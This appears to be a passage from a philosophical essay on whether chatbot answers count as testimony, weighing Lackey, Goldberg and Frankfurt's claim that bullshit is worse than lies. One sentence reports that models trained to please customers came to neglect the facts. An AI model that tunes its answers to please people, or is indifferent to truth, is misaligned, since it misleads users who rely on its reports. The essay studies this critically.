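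Another of Lackey's examples counts against the "assurance view", on which a hearer's belief is justified partly by the guarantee a speaker gives in telling her something. Your friend tells you that the ice cream shop is open, and a stranger called Evelyn overhears. Your friend gave his guarantee only to you. But if you and Evelyn are equally good at judging what people say, and know the same things about your friend, her belief seems to be as well supported as yours, so the guarantee has apparently added nothing. Defenders of the view can reply that a guarantee counts only when the speaker is reliable, but *The epistemology of testimonal trust* points out that the speaker's reliability then seems to provide all the justification.

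In the historian's case, the argument is that a chatbot that is right about stations 99% of the time gives her everything she could want, no matter what she thinks it is doing. Similarly, most people have a vague or mistaken idea of how a digital thermometer works, and nobody has wronged them.

These examples prove less than they seem to. Stella's pupils are wrong about what she believes, but they are right that the lesson passes on what biologists have found out. Her insincerity does no harm because the textbook connects her words to the facts. The example shows that a source need not be sincere, but it gives no reason to think that a source needs no connection to the facts. In Evelyn's case, your friend has a reason to be careful about the shop's opening hours, since you can complain to him if he sends you there for nothing. Being answerable to one person can make a speaker more reliable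 for everyone who hears him, so Evelyn may be benefiting from a guarantee that she did not receive.

Goldberg argues that relying on a speaker differs from relying on an instrument in ways that matter to knowledge, and he explains the difference through social practices and the expectations they support. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) holds that when chatbots give us facts and analysis, we treat them as informants whose testimony we engage with, rather than as mere sources of information like thermometers. *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI* (2024) argues that neither category fits beliefs that come from chatbots. Freiman (2024) proposes a new category, "AI-testimony", and denies that a chatbot can be trusted in the way a person can.

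When you use an instrument, you have to watch for its failures yourself. A careful user of a simple glass thermometer learns its range and doesn't put it in boiling jam if the scale stops at 50 degrees, because she doesn't expect it to warn her. When she asks an archivist about a railway station, she leaves part of that job to him and expects him to tell her if the records for that line have been lost. If she relies on a chatbot in the same way and it gives no such warnings, nobody is checking for problems like missing records.

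So reliability is all a listener needs, provided she knows where it ends. If a user's questions stay within that limit, her mistake about the system's purpose doesn't lead her into mistakes about facts, and whether anyone has wronged her depends on how she came to make it. If a company encouraged the mistake to win her business, she has a real complaint, though usually a smaller one than if it had given her the wrong year. If nobody encouraged it, she has simply misunderstood a machine. If she would have used the date even knowing it was a guess, it is hard to see what complaint she has.

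### Whether bullshit is the greater enemy

Frankfurt held that bullshit is a greater enemy of the truth than lies are. If he was right, and if his claim also applies to chatbots, misleading people about purpose might be more serious than misleading them about content.

The philosopher Quassim Cassam doubts the claim even for people. In *When is bullshit real bullshit?* (2026), an essay for the Dublin Review of Books, he asks what could be more dangerous than liars such as Hitler and Goebbels, who used colossal falsehoods to promote genocide. He thinks bullshitters look relatively harmless by comparison, and that we need not take them seriously. He reports that Frankfurt, in a postscript included in the 2025 anniversary edition of *On Bullshit*, calls indifference to truth "extremely dangerous" because civilised life and its institutions depend on respect for the distinction between true and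 false. Cassam replies that even if all this is true, lies could still be worse.

Suppose a well-informed liar always gives the answer he believes to be false, and so is right only 10% of the time. The trusting listener's error is 0.73 with the liar, compared with 0.41 with a bullshitter whose answers are no better than coin tosses. Once she knows what each speaker is doing, the bullshitter leaves her with the larger error. She can give each of the liar's answers a credence of 0.1, which reduces her error to 0.09. The bullshitter's answers are useless to her, so the best she can do is ignore them and accept an error of 0.25.

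This gives Frankfurt limited support. Few liars lie about everything, so their answers are seldom this easy to reverse. Most questions also have more than two possible answers. If the historian knows that a liar's answer of 1881 is false, she can rule out only that year.

Frankfurt's own argument was that bullshitting may wear away the speaker's habit of attending to the facts. He offered no evidence for this claim about human psychology, and it cannot apply directly to a chatbot that never had the habit. The historian's conversation did not make the model that answered her any more careless.

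Training can still cause something like the loss of a habit, as it did when Liang and colleagues rewarded small models for pleasing customers. But the cause is the reward, which engineers can change, whereas a lifelong bullshitter might find it much harder to reform.

Frankfurt's worry may fit the historian better than the chatbot. After a year of quick and mostly correct answers, she might stop going to the archive and lose the habit of asking where a date comes from. Losing that habit need not be bad, since people with calculators have lost the habit of long division without much harm. But it is bad if some of the answers are unreliable, she can't tell which, and she has forgotten how to check them.

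Another version of the argument does not depend on anyone's habits. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Truth and Truthfulness* summarises Williams as arguing that people need trust because they need to cooperate, and that trust requires truthfulness. Frankfurt's postscript makes much the same point about institutions. A chatbot can weaken this kind of trust without having a character that could decline. Suppose the historian prints 1874 without a source. Years later, a researcher who cannot decide between 1874 and 1876 finds the earlier year in her book. He then asks a new chatbot, which has learned the date from the same book, and concludes that two independent sources agree, though both go back to a single guess. Because the guess was right, he ends up with the right year. If it had been wrong, the agreement would have looked just as convincing, and the wrong year would by then have been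 the popular answer. A lie can enter the record in the same way, but only if someone wants a false date there, and hardly anyone has a reason to lie about a small railway station.
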